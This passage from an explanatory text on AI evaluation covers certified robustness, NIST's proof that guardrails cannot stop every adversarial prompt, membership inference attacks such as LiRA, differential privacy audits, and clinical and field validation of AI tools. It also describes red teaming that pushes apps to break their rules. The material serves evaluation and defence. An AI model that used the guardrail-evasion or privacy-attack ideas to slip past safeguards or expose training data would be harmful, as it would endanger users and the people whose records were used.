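The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. A change of size d can lower the leading answer's score by at most d/σ standard deviations and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. With d = 0.4, the leading answer's score falls from 1.28 to 0.48 at worst, which is a probability of 68%. The two answers could tie only when d reaches 0.64.

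On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues produced a classifier that was certifiably correct on 49% of photographs for all changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every input value. A limit of 0.5 allows only small changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could alter one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or every value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale. The 49% is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy under such changes, because an attack may fail even when the classifier's answer could not be certified.

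The guarantee has several other limits:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes, smoothing replaces the original classifier, so a product that runs the original has no certificate.
- It is probabilistic and holds around one input at a time, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes clear. The software estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.
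- It covers changes only up to the radius R. Rotating a photograph slightly may hardly alter how it looks to a person, but can alter thousands of pixel values and go far beyond R.
- It guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A smoothed classifier can be certifiably wrong.

This method doesn't suit records well. If a sepsis record shows whether a patient has had a blood test as 0 or 1, changing that entry is a change of length 1, well outside a radius of 0.64. Adding normally distributed noise to a yes-or-no entry also makes little sense. A certificate is most convincing when the changes it allows closely match those an attacker could make, which is seldom the case for a hospital record or a written prompt.

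### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST publicised a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a language model from carrying out forbidden requests. Vassilev first set it out in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and then published the final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* (Vassilev, 2026).

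Vassilev treats every prompt as a string of characters and every guardrail as a checker. The checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can be of any length. The argument then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
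2. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Another program could then search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
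4. That search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. If the code takes up a million bits and n is a billion, the whole program is about 1,000,030 bits long. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a billion bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction.

For a large enough n, the checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it, and NIST's summary is that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

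That conclusion goes further than the four steps justify. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a harmful prompt without any information about such programs. The steps also deal only with prompts that the policy already blocks, so they don't produce one that gets through. A filter that refused every prompt would stop every attack, though it would make the system useless. The proof does establish that no checker can verify every truth about prompts, which makes perfect guardrails look less plausible but doesn't rule them out.

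Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so listing all the harmful ones is logically possible. In practice there are far too many to go through, as there are with hospital records.

Neither version shows attackers how to construct a successful prompt. The proof also gives no estimate of how many such prompts exist or how long it would take to find one, so a hospital can't use it to decide which of two chatbots is safer. It is even less relevant to the sepsis alert, which accepts records instead of prompts and has no forbidden requests to refuse.

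NIST advises organisations to keep teams searching for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have. The proof doesn't show that this will work, since an updated set of guardrails is still finite, and Vassilev writes only that updating "may be effective". His advice rests more on the fact that attackers adapt and can phrase a request in endless ways.

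Limiting the damage is probably the safest of the three parts, because it doesn't depend on predicting the attack. A hospital chatbot with no access to the prescribing system can't change a prescription, whatever prompt it receives. Guardrails need repeated testing, and testers should report which version they attacked with each result, because an update that blocks one prompt may let through another that the old version blocked.

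## Testing for privacy leaks

Privacy is a counterexample to premise 7, that no other property of the system matters, because an accurate model can still reveal whose records it was trained on. Training reduces a model's errors on the training examples, so the model is usually more confident about those examples than about new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier that correctly classified 92% of new photographs and 100% of those it had trained on. An attacker can exploit that gap, but an accuracy test doesn't show it because it properly leaves out the training data.

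Information can leak in three ways:

| Leak | What an outsider learns | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | That a particular record was in the training data | An insurer who already has a patient's record works out from the alert's risk scores that the seller trained on it |
| Reproduction | What a training record contains | A chatbot trained on discharge letters repeats part of one |
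| Disclosure in use | Information the system received after training | A chatbot with access to live records tells one patient about another |

Learning that a person's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information, even to an insurer that already has the record. If the seller had trained a model only on patients with HIV, for example, the insurer would learn the person's diagnosis.

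### Membership inference as a statistical test

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues define it as a game in which an examiner trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say which kind of record it is.

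The simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's error on it is low. This works badly because some records are easy to predict. The sepsis alert would have low error on a textbook case whether or not it had trained on that patient.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) allows for this by judging each record separately. The attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, half of them with the record and half without. The models' confidence about the record, after rescaling, forms roughly a normal distribution in each half. If c is the target model's rescaled confidence, the attacker calculates:

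Λ = p(c | record in training data) / p(c | record not in training data)

Suppose that for an unusual patient the average confidence is 3 with the record and 1 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. If the target's confidence is 3.5, Λ is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For a typical patient, the averages might be 5 and 4.8 with the same standard deviation, so a confidence of 5 gives a Λ of 1.02, which is almost no evidence.

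The attacker answers "member" when Λ is above some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Evaluators used to report an attack's average accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why this is misleading. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but attack A exposes some people completely, while attack B is useless.

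The same problem arose in practice. The simplest attack on the image classifier was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs it was most confident were members, so it could reliably identify only non-members. The team therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simplest attack found none of the members and LiRA found 8.4% of them.

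A low false-positive rate matters most when members are rare. If half of the attacker's candidates are members, about 99% of LiRA's positive predictions at this threshold are correct. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than half are correct, for the same reason that most of the sepsis alert's warnings are false alarms.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers have disagreed about whether membership inference works on large language models. Several studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

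Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, explain why those results are unreliable. The studies used text from before the model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members, so an attack could score well just by detecting that a passage was recent, for instance because it mentioned a new product. When members and non-members came from the same source, these attacks often did barely better than guessing.

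That left open whether language models resist membership inference or the attacks were weak. Most of the attacks had not used reference models, which are very expensive to train at this scale. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that attacks without a separate threshold for each text mostly detect non-members, as the simplest attack did on photographs.

Hayes and colleagues settled part of the question by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on a random half of a pool of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance. With the usual single pass through the data, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which means the attack clearly worked, but not very well. Repetition made it stronger, and training with two passes through half as much text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

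These figures don't show that leading models are safe. Among the models trained in the usual way, the most vulnerable had 85 million parameters and the largest had an AUC of only 0.553. But vulnerability didn't fall steadily with size, so it is hard to extrapolate to much larger models. An AUC is also an average, so it can be low even when an attack exposes some people with certainty. Attack A does this, and its AUC would be only about 0.51.

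A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own letters than to train one from scratch. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that try to identify which texts were used to fine-tune a model. In one comparison, the highest AUC was 0.72, and the best true-positive rate was 5.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker would miss most of the letters in a 10,000-letter training set but correctly identify 530, which a hospital might find unacceptable.

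### Copied text

Evaluators usually count a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening, continues with the original text. Google used this measure in *VaultGemma* (2025), a report on a small language model of the same name. The team sampled about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and compared the 50 it generated next with the original. They counted a perfect match as exact memorisation and a match with edits of up to 10% as approximate memorisation.

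The test detected memorisation in all the ordinary models in Google's Gemma family, though less in newer ones. It detected none in VaultGemma, which Google trained with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

Finding no cases in a million is good evidence that copying is rare, but the true rate could still be about three in a million. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a rate of three in a million would mean nearly 400,000 memorised passages. The test also counts only near-copies, so a chatbot that gave a patient's diagnosis in different words would pass.

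Testing whether a passage was in a model's training data can't replace testing whether the model will reproduce it, or vice versa. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA, a membership inference attack, identified a passage as training data and how easily they could extract that passage from the model.

### Why failed attacks prove little

A seller can't prove that a model is safe by reporting that expert testers attacked it and learned nothing. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference, or telling whether a record was in the training data, as the most general form of data leakage, and extracting records as a stronger attack. A model that prevented membership inference would therefore prevent extraction too. But proving that a model does this would take the best possible attack on the most exposed record,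 and testers have only the attacks they know.

A failed attack does not rule out leakage that a stronger attack would find. Carlini and colleagues ran seven earlier attacks on their image classifier at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Four found at most 0.3% of members, and the best found 2.2%. An auditor who had used those attacks would have reported little leakage, but LiRA then found 8.4% of members in the same kind of model.

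### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting every possible attack at once. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε is 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so the record makes almost no difference. The factor is 7.4 when ε is 2 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

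The allowance, δ, has to be tiny, because a process that did nothing but publish each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a δ of 0.001 and 10,000 records, it would publish about ten of them.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. The limit keeps any single example from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

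The guarantee doesn't cover conclusions that would be the same without a person's record. If a model learns from other patients that low blood pressure is a warning sign of sepsis, someone who knows a patient's blood pressure can use the model to infer that patient's risk, even if the patient never contributed any data.

### Auditing the guarantee

A membership attack can test a claim of differential privacy. Let S contain every model that would make the attacker answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's TPR. If it wasn't, the probability is the FPR. The definition therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to:

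ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose an attack on the sepsis alert identifies 5% of the records in its training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is 0.00001. Then ε is at least ln((0.05 − 0.00001)/0.001), or about 3.9.

The auditor has to allow for chance, especially in the false positives. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, these rates correspond to 500 true positives and only 10 false positives. If the tests are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident only that ε is at least about 3.2.

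An audit gives a lower bound on ε, while a proof gives an upper bound. If the seller has proved that ε is at most 8, an audit result of 3.9 is consistent with the proof, and the true value is between 3.9 and 8. If the seller claims to have proved that ε is at most 2, the same result means there is an error in the proof, the software or the audit. Audits can therefore catch mistakes in a product even when its mathematics looks sound.

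A low audit result is much weaker evidence, because the attack may simply have been weak. If we ignore δ, LiRA's 8.4% on the image classifier implies an ε of at least 4.4, while the best earlier attack would give 3.1 and the simplest would give no useful bound. A proof, by contrast, covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if its assumptions hold and the software correctly implements the algorithm it describes.

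### VaultGemma and the cost in accuracy

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2025, was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has a proven ε of at most 2.0, with a δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. No membership attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% could therefore identify more than about 0.74% of members.

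The record in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeat as a separate record. The standard calculation multiplies ε by the number of sequences, so ε could be as high as 14 for a page that appears seven times, which would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of more than a million. The model may leak far less, but the proof doesn't establish that.

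The protection also reduced the model's accuracy:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

Google says VaultGemma is comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training may not account for all of the gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's training data and older methods. The largest gap in the table is in general knowledge, which is plausible because private training treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

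*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap when the models wrote about a topic at length. It used FactScore, which measures the share of a text's factual statements that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, the scores were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7% respectively.

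### The cost to small groups

Differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for groups with few records. Suppose that in one training step, the records of 1,000 patients from a large group each push the model one unit in a direction that improves its predictions for that group, while the records of 10 patients from a small group each push it one unit in another direction. If the noise added for privacy is typically 20 units, it hardly affects the large group's total push of 1,000 but is about twice the small group's total of 10.

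Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. A model that classified people's sex from photographs was less accurate on Black people's faces than on white people's, and differential privacy widened the gap.

A hospital that checked only the average could miss a large drop in sensitivity for one group. Suppose a private version of the sepsis alert found 117 of the 160 cases in group A and 14 of the 40 in group B. Group B's sensitivity would fall from 50% to 35%, while group A's would fall only from 75% to 73%. Overall sensitivity would fall from 70% to 65.5%, which the hospital might accept in exchange for privacy.

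Leaving out differential privacy may also harm the patients in Group B. Carlini and colleagues note that unusual examples can have an outsized effect on a model, which makes them easier to identify. Collecting more records from Group B would help with both this exposure and the extra missed cases that differential privacy could cause, because the group's patients would no longer be unusual.

### Information given to a deployed system

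Private training can't protect a record that the system looks up later. Many chatbots search a database for relevant documents and add them to the model's prompt, so the prompt may contain a patient's letter even if the model wasn't trained on any patient data.

The hospital can test for this kind of leak by adding invented patients with distinctive details to the database. Testers then log in as users who aren't allowed to see those records and check whether the details appear in any reply. This tests the whole system, including the access controls that a test of the model alone would miss.

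*ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the similarity scores that retrieval systems use to choose documents. In tests with one of Google's Gemma 3 models and a database of 22,880 entries, accuracy was 55% without the protection and 39% with an ε of 1. It returned to 55% only with an ε of 100 and a δ of 0.01, which make the privacy guarantee practically meaningless. Most hospitals would probably do better to stop the chatbot from searching records that the user isn't allowed to read.

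Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) of 4 December that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and the related model training.

### Checking a seller's claim

A seller can truthfully call a product differentially private even if it offers very little protection. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody could re-identify a person in the database, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, access to a model with an ε of 2 can raise that estimate to at most about 7%, while an ε of 8 allows it to reach about 97%.

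In March 2025, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) as Special Publication 800-226. It arranges what an evaluator should check into a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the pyramid covers the privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, usefulness, bias, the trust model, security and data collection.

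For the sepsis alert, the unit of privacy might be the most revealing detail. If the seller's ε of 0.5 applies to a single lab result and a patient has 40 results, the standard calculation gives that patient an ε of 20. The trust model specifies who sees the records before the software adds noise. Security and data collection matter because a thief who copies the seller's original files doesn't need to attack the model. A buyer should therefore ask what ε and δ are, what one "record" means, who can see the raw data, and whether anyone has audited the software.

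### When a model counts as anonymous

Under EU law, the result of a privacy test can determine whether data protection rules apply to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure the regulation is applied consistently across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

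Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must decide case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

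The standard applies to every person, so a good average isn't enough. An attack that exposed one patient in a thousand with certainty would count against the model, even if the attack did no better than guessing for everyone else. The opinion sets no maximum for ε or for an attack's success rate, which leaves developers unsure how much protection is sufficient.

Developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence about how they chose and filtered their data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks, though none of these is decisive alone. The EDPB says that successful testing "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks", as Carlini and colleagues' results also suggest. A regulator may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule if it can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures.

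The opinion relied partly on guidance from 2014, which the EDPB is now replacing. Consultation on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) closed on 30 October. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data may count as anonymous under the draft if no unique combination of details relates to one person, nobody can link a record to the same person in another dataset, and the data don't support specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual.

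Under the draft, whether information counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. The same information might be anonymous for a hospital that cannot identify the people behind it, but personal data for a seller that still has the original records.

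## Whether test results hold in real use

All the figures for the sepsis alert so far come from the seller's archive. The hospital needs to know what will happen when its own nurses use the alert on its own patients. Real-context validity is the degree to which test results hold for actual users in the actual setting, and an evaluator can approach that setting in stages:

| Evidence | What it adds |
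|---|---|
| Held-out data | Cases the model did not train on, usually from the same source as the training data |
| Data from another site | Different patients, staff, equipment and record-keeping |
| Silent running | The live data feed, with its gaps and delays, while staff see no alerts |
| Field test | People who read the output and decide what to do with it |
| Randomised trial | A fair comparison with what happens without the system |
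| Monitoring after release | Rare failures, and changes that happen after the tests |

Later stages are generally slower and more expensive, so it makes sense to reject a bad product early. But a later stage doesn't always give a particular buyer better evidence. For example, a small rural hospital may learn more from running a product silently on its own wards for two months than from a randomised trial at a large teaching hospital.

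### Fewer cases at a second site

Suppose the hospital also runs a smaller site where 0.5% of patients develop sepsis instead of 2%, and the alert's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Of 10,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis and the alert finds 35 of them. It also flags 3.7% of the other 9,950, or about 366 people. The positive predictive value therefore falls from 28% to about 9%, and nurses answer about ten false alarms for every true alarm instead of two or three. Accuracy rises slightly, to 96.2%, because there are fewer cases to miss.

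The risk scores would also be too high. If they were calibrated on the seller's patients and only the rate of sepsis has changed, from 2% to 0.5%, the odds of sepsis at every score are about a quarter of what they were, since (0.5/99.5)/(2/98) is 0.246. A displayed risk of 30% is odds of 0.43, and multiplying by 0.246 gives odds of 0.105, or a real risk of about 10%. The site could correct all its scores this way, but only if the assumption holds, which it may not at real hospitals.

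### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model distinguished patients who develop sepsis from those who don't with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations elsewhere with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals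 could evidently match the developer's figure, but a buyer could not know in advance whether it would be one of them.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives several possible reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it may partly have detected what doctors already suspected. Some comparisons also used outcome labels not based on clinical criteria.

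Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this is a different type of model, trained locally to predict Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues then studied 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

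| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This time the independent AUCs were close to Epic's or better. The second version also did better than the first at every site. The first version's AUCs at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. However, every site had tuned the new model on its own past records before using it, so the study is good evidence for tuning a model locally and then checking it, but not for installing a model tuned elsewhere.

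The false-positive rate varied fourfold across sites at the same sensitivity, so the calculation for the 0.5% site could easily be wrong. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value than Michigan. The mix of patients probably explains part of this. Half the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients may have been easy to rule out. The same threshold would not have worked at every site either, since a cutoff of 37 at Emory found the same share of cases as a cutoff of 14 at Michigan.

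The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there to 42%.

The false alarm rate depends on whether each visit or each score counts as one prediction. The positive predictive values in the table count each visit once. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and modelled a rule that blocks further alerts for eight hours after the first.

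In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan result.

### Running a model silently

When the four health systems switched to the new version, the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background. Running a product silently is also a good way to test it before anyone relies on it, because the model can use only the data that has arrived when it scores a patient. Archived records can make a model look better than it is. For example, they may list a lab result under the time the blood sample was taken, even though the ward received the result two hours later.

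Hiding a model's alerts from doctors also keeps the alerts from affecting the outcome data. The Sepsis-3 criteria in Wong and colleagues' study require a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. A live alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which might make a false alarm look correct. It could also lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage, and the correct warning would then look false. The new version's alerts were live during the study and the old version's were not, so the comparison wasn't perfectly even. The effect may have been small, since the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at every site.

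The smaller site could run the sepsis alert silently for three months. With 1,000 patients a month, about 15 would develop sepsis. If the alert found 11 of them, its sensitivity would be 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 89%. That range is too wide to distinguish a good product from a mediocre one. But the site would also count about 110 false alarms, enough for a fairly precise estimate of the extra work. A silent trial can't show whether nurses would respond to the alerts.

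### NIST's field tests

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which people took part in the testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models. The three tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, and plan a trip.

The applications went through three levels of testing. In model testing, they received a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the meal planner to suggest a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used them for ordinary purposes and filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also judged the conversations from all three levels.

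Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) combines these results. It converts each answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and then summarises the answers in steps, mostly by averaging. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels. NIST published these examples:

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
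|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel application | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television application | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

These figures don't show which application is better, because each row covers a different application doing a different task. NIST warns that such comparisons aren't meaningful.

Results for the same application differ between levels of testing. The travel application looked almost faultless on scripted prompts but did worse when people used it. The meal planner had its worst results on scripted prompts and its best in ordinary use. Scripted tests can therefore overstate or understate how well an application works in real use, so a buyer can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard amount.

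Part of the disagreement arises because the field score is partly based on a user questionnaire, which model testing did not include. On the annotators' judgements alone, the meal planner scored 6.30, 3.74 and 3.56 at the three levels, so the gap is smaller but still large. The gap also appears on a single question about basic functionality, where the scores were 9.00, 3.15 and 1.88.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also gave the field conversations much better scores. The third is plausible, because all eight prompts in the script were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request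 for them "the more raw, the better".

The index takes the highest score, so those eight prompts determined the meal planner's overall result. This cautious rule stops good results at one level from hiding bad ones at another, but it also means the noisiest level can determine the score.

The pilot was small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the index has no measure of uncertainty. NIST chose which questions would count towards the score after the testing. At least one question may have measured the annotators more than the products. On irrelevant or superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Three different products are very unlikely to have such similar faults.

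NIST plans to add weights and measures of uncertainty, and in September 2026 it published a planning manual for evaluations of this type. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't designed for certification or oversight. ARIA's field tests also fall short of real use, because testers carried out assigned tasks and didn't have to act on the results, for example by eating a meal.

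### A trial in breast screening

A field test can show that people like a product and use it sensibly, but an evaluator needs a comparison group to show that they do better than they would have without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody has recorded. If wards volunteered for the sepsis alert, the most motivated nurses might all be on the wards that had it.

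In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, software first estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, and normally only the high-risk images went to two radiologists.

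| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The groups differed by 11 cases, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between two groups of this size. The trial's main aim was only to check that AI-supported screening did not increase these cancers by more than 20%. The result was within that limit, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

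The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't mean women in the AI group were healthier afterwards. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 are probably dangerous tumours that doctors treated early. Others may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Finding out how many there are of each will take much longer follow-up.

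The trial is far stronger evidence than a score on archived images because it tested radiologists and software working together on real patients. But the reduction in workload may not carry over to countries where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

### What people do with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared language models alone with people using them. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, any source the person liked. They also gave the situations directly to the models.

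| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, but much of it was lost in the conversation. Users often left out important details and didn't always adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions.

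The researchers also found that two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and conversations in which another language model played the patient, would not have predicted this. A hospital that tested a symptom chatbot only with simulated patients could therefore expect much better results than its real patients would get.

These models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Newer ones probably know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. They may also be better at asking for missing details, and repeating the study would show whether that makes a real difference. The participants were also healthy volunteers working from written descriptions. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse.

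### Measuring uplift

Researchers call a study like this a human uplift study. Uplift is the average result of people with the AI minus the average result of people without it. Despite its name, uplift can be zero, as it roughly was for the chatbots, or negative. The calculation doesn't use the model's own score. NIST lists the lack of human or other non-AI baselines among the open problems in AI measurement, and nobody can calculate uplift without such a baseline.

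In November 2026, NIST published a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift can be measured for harmful tasks as well as useful ones. An evaluator might measure how much a chatbot helps nurses recognise sepsis, or helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work.

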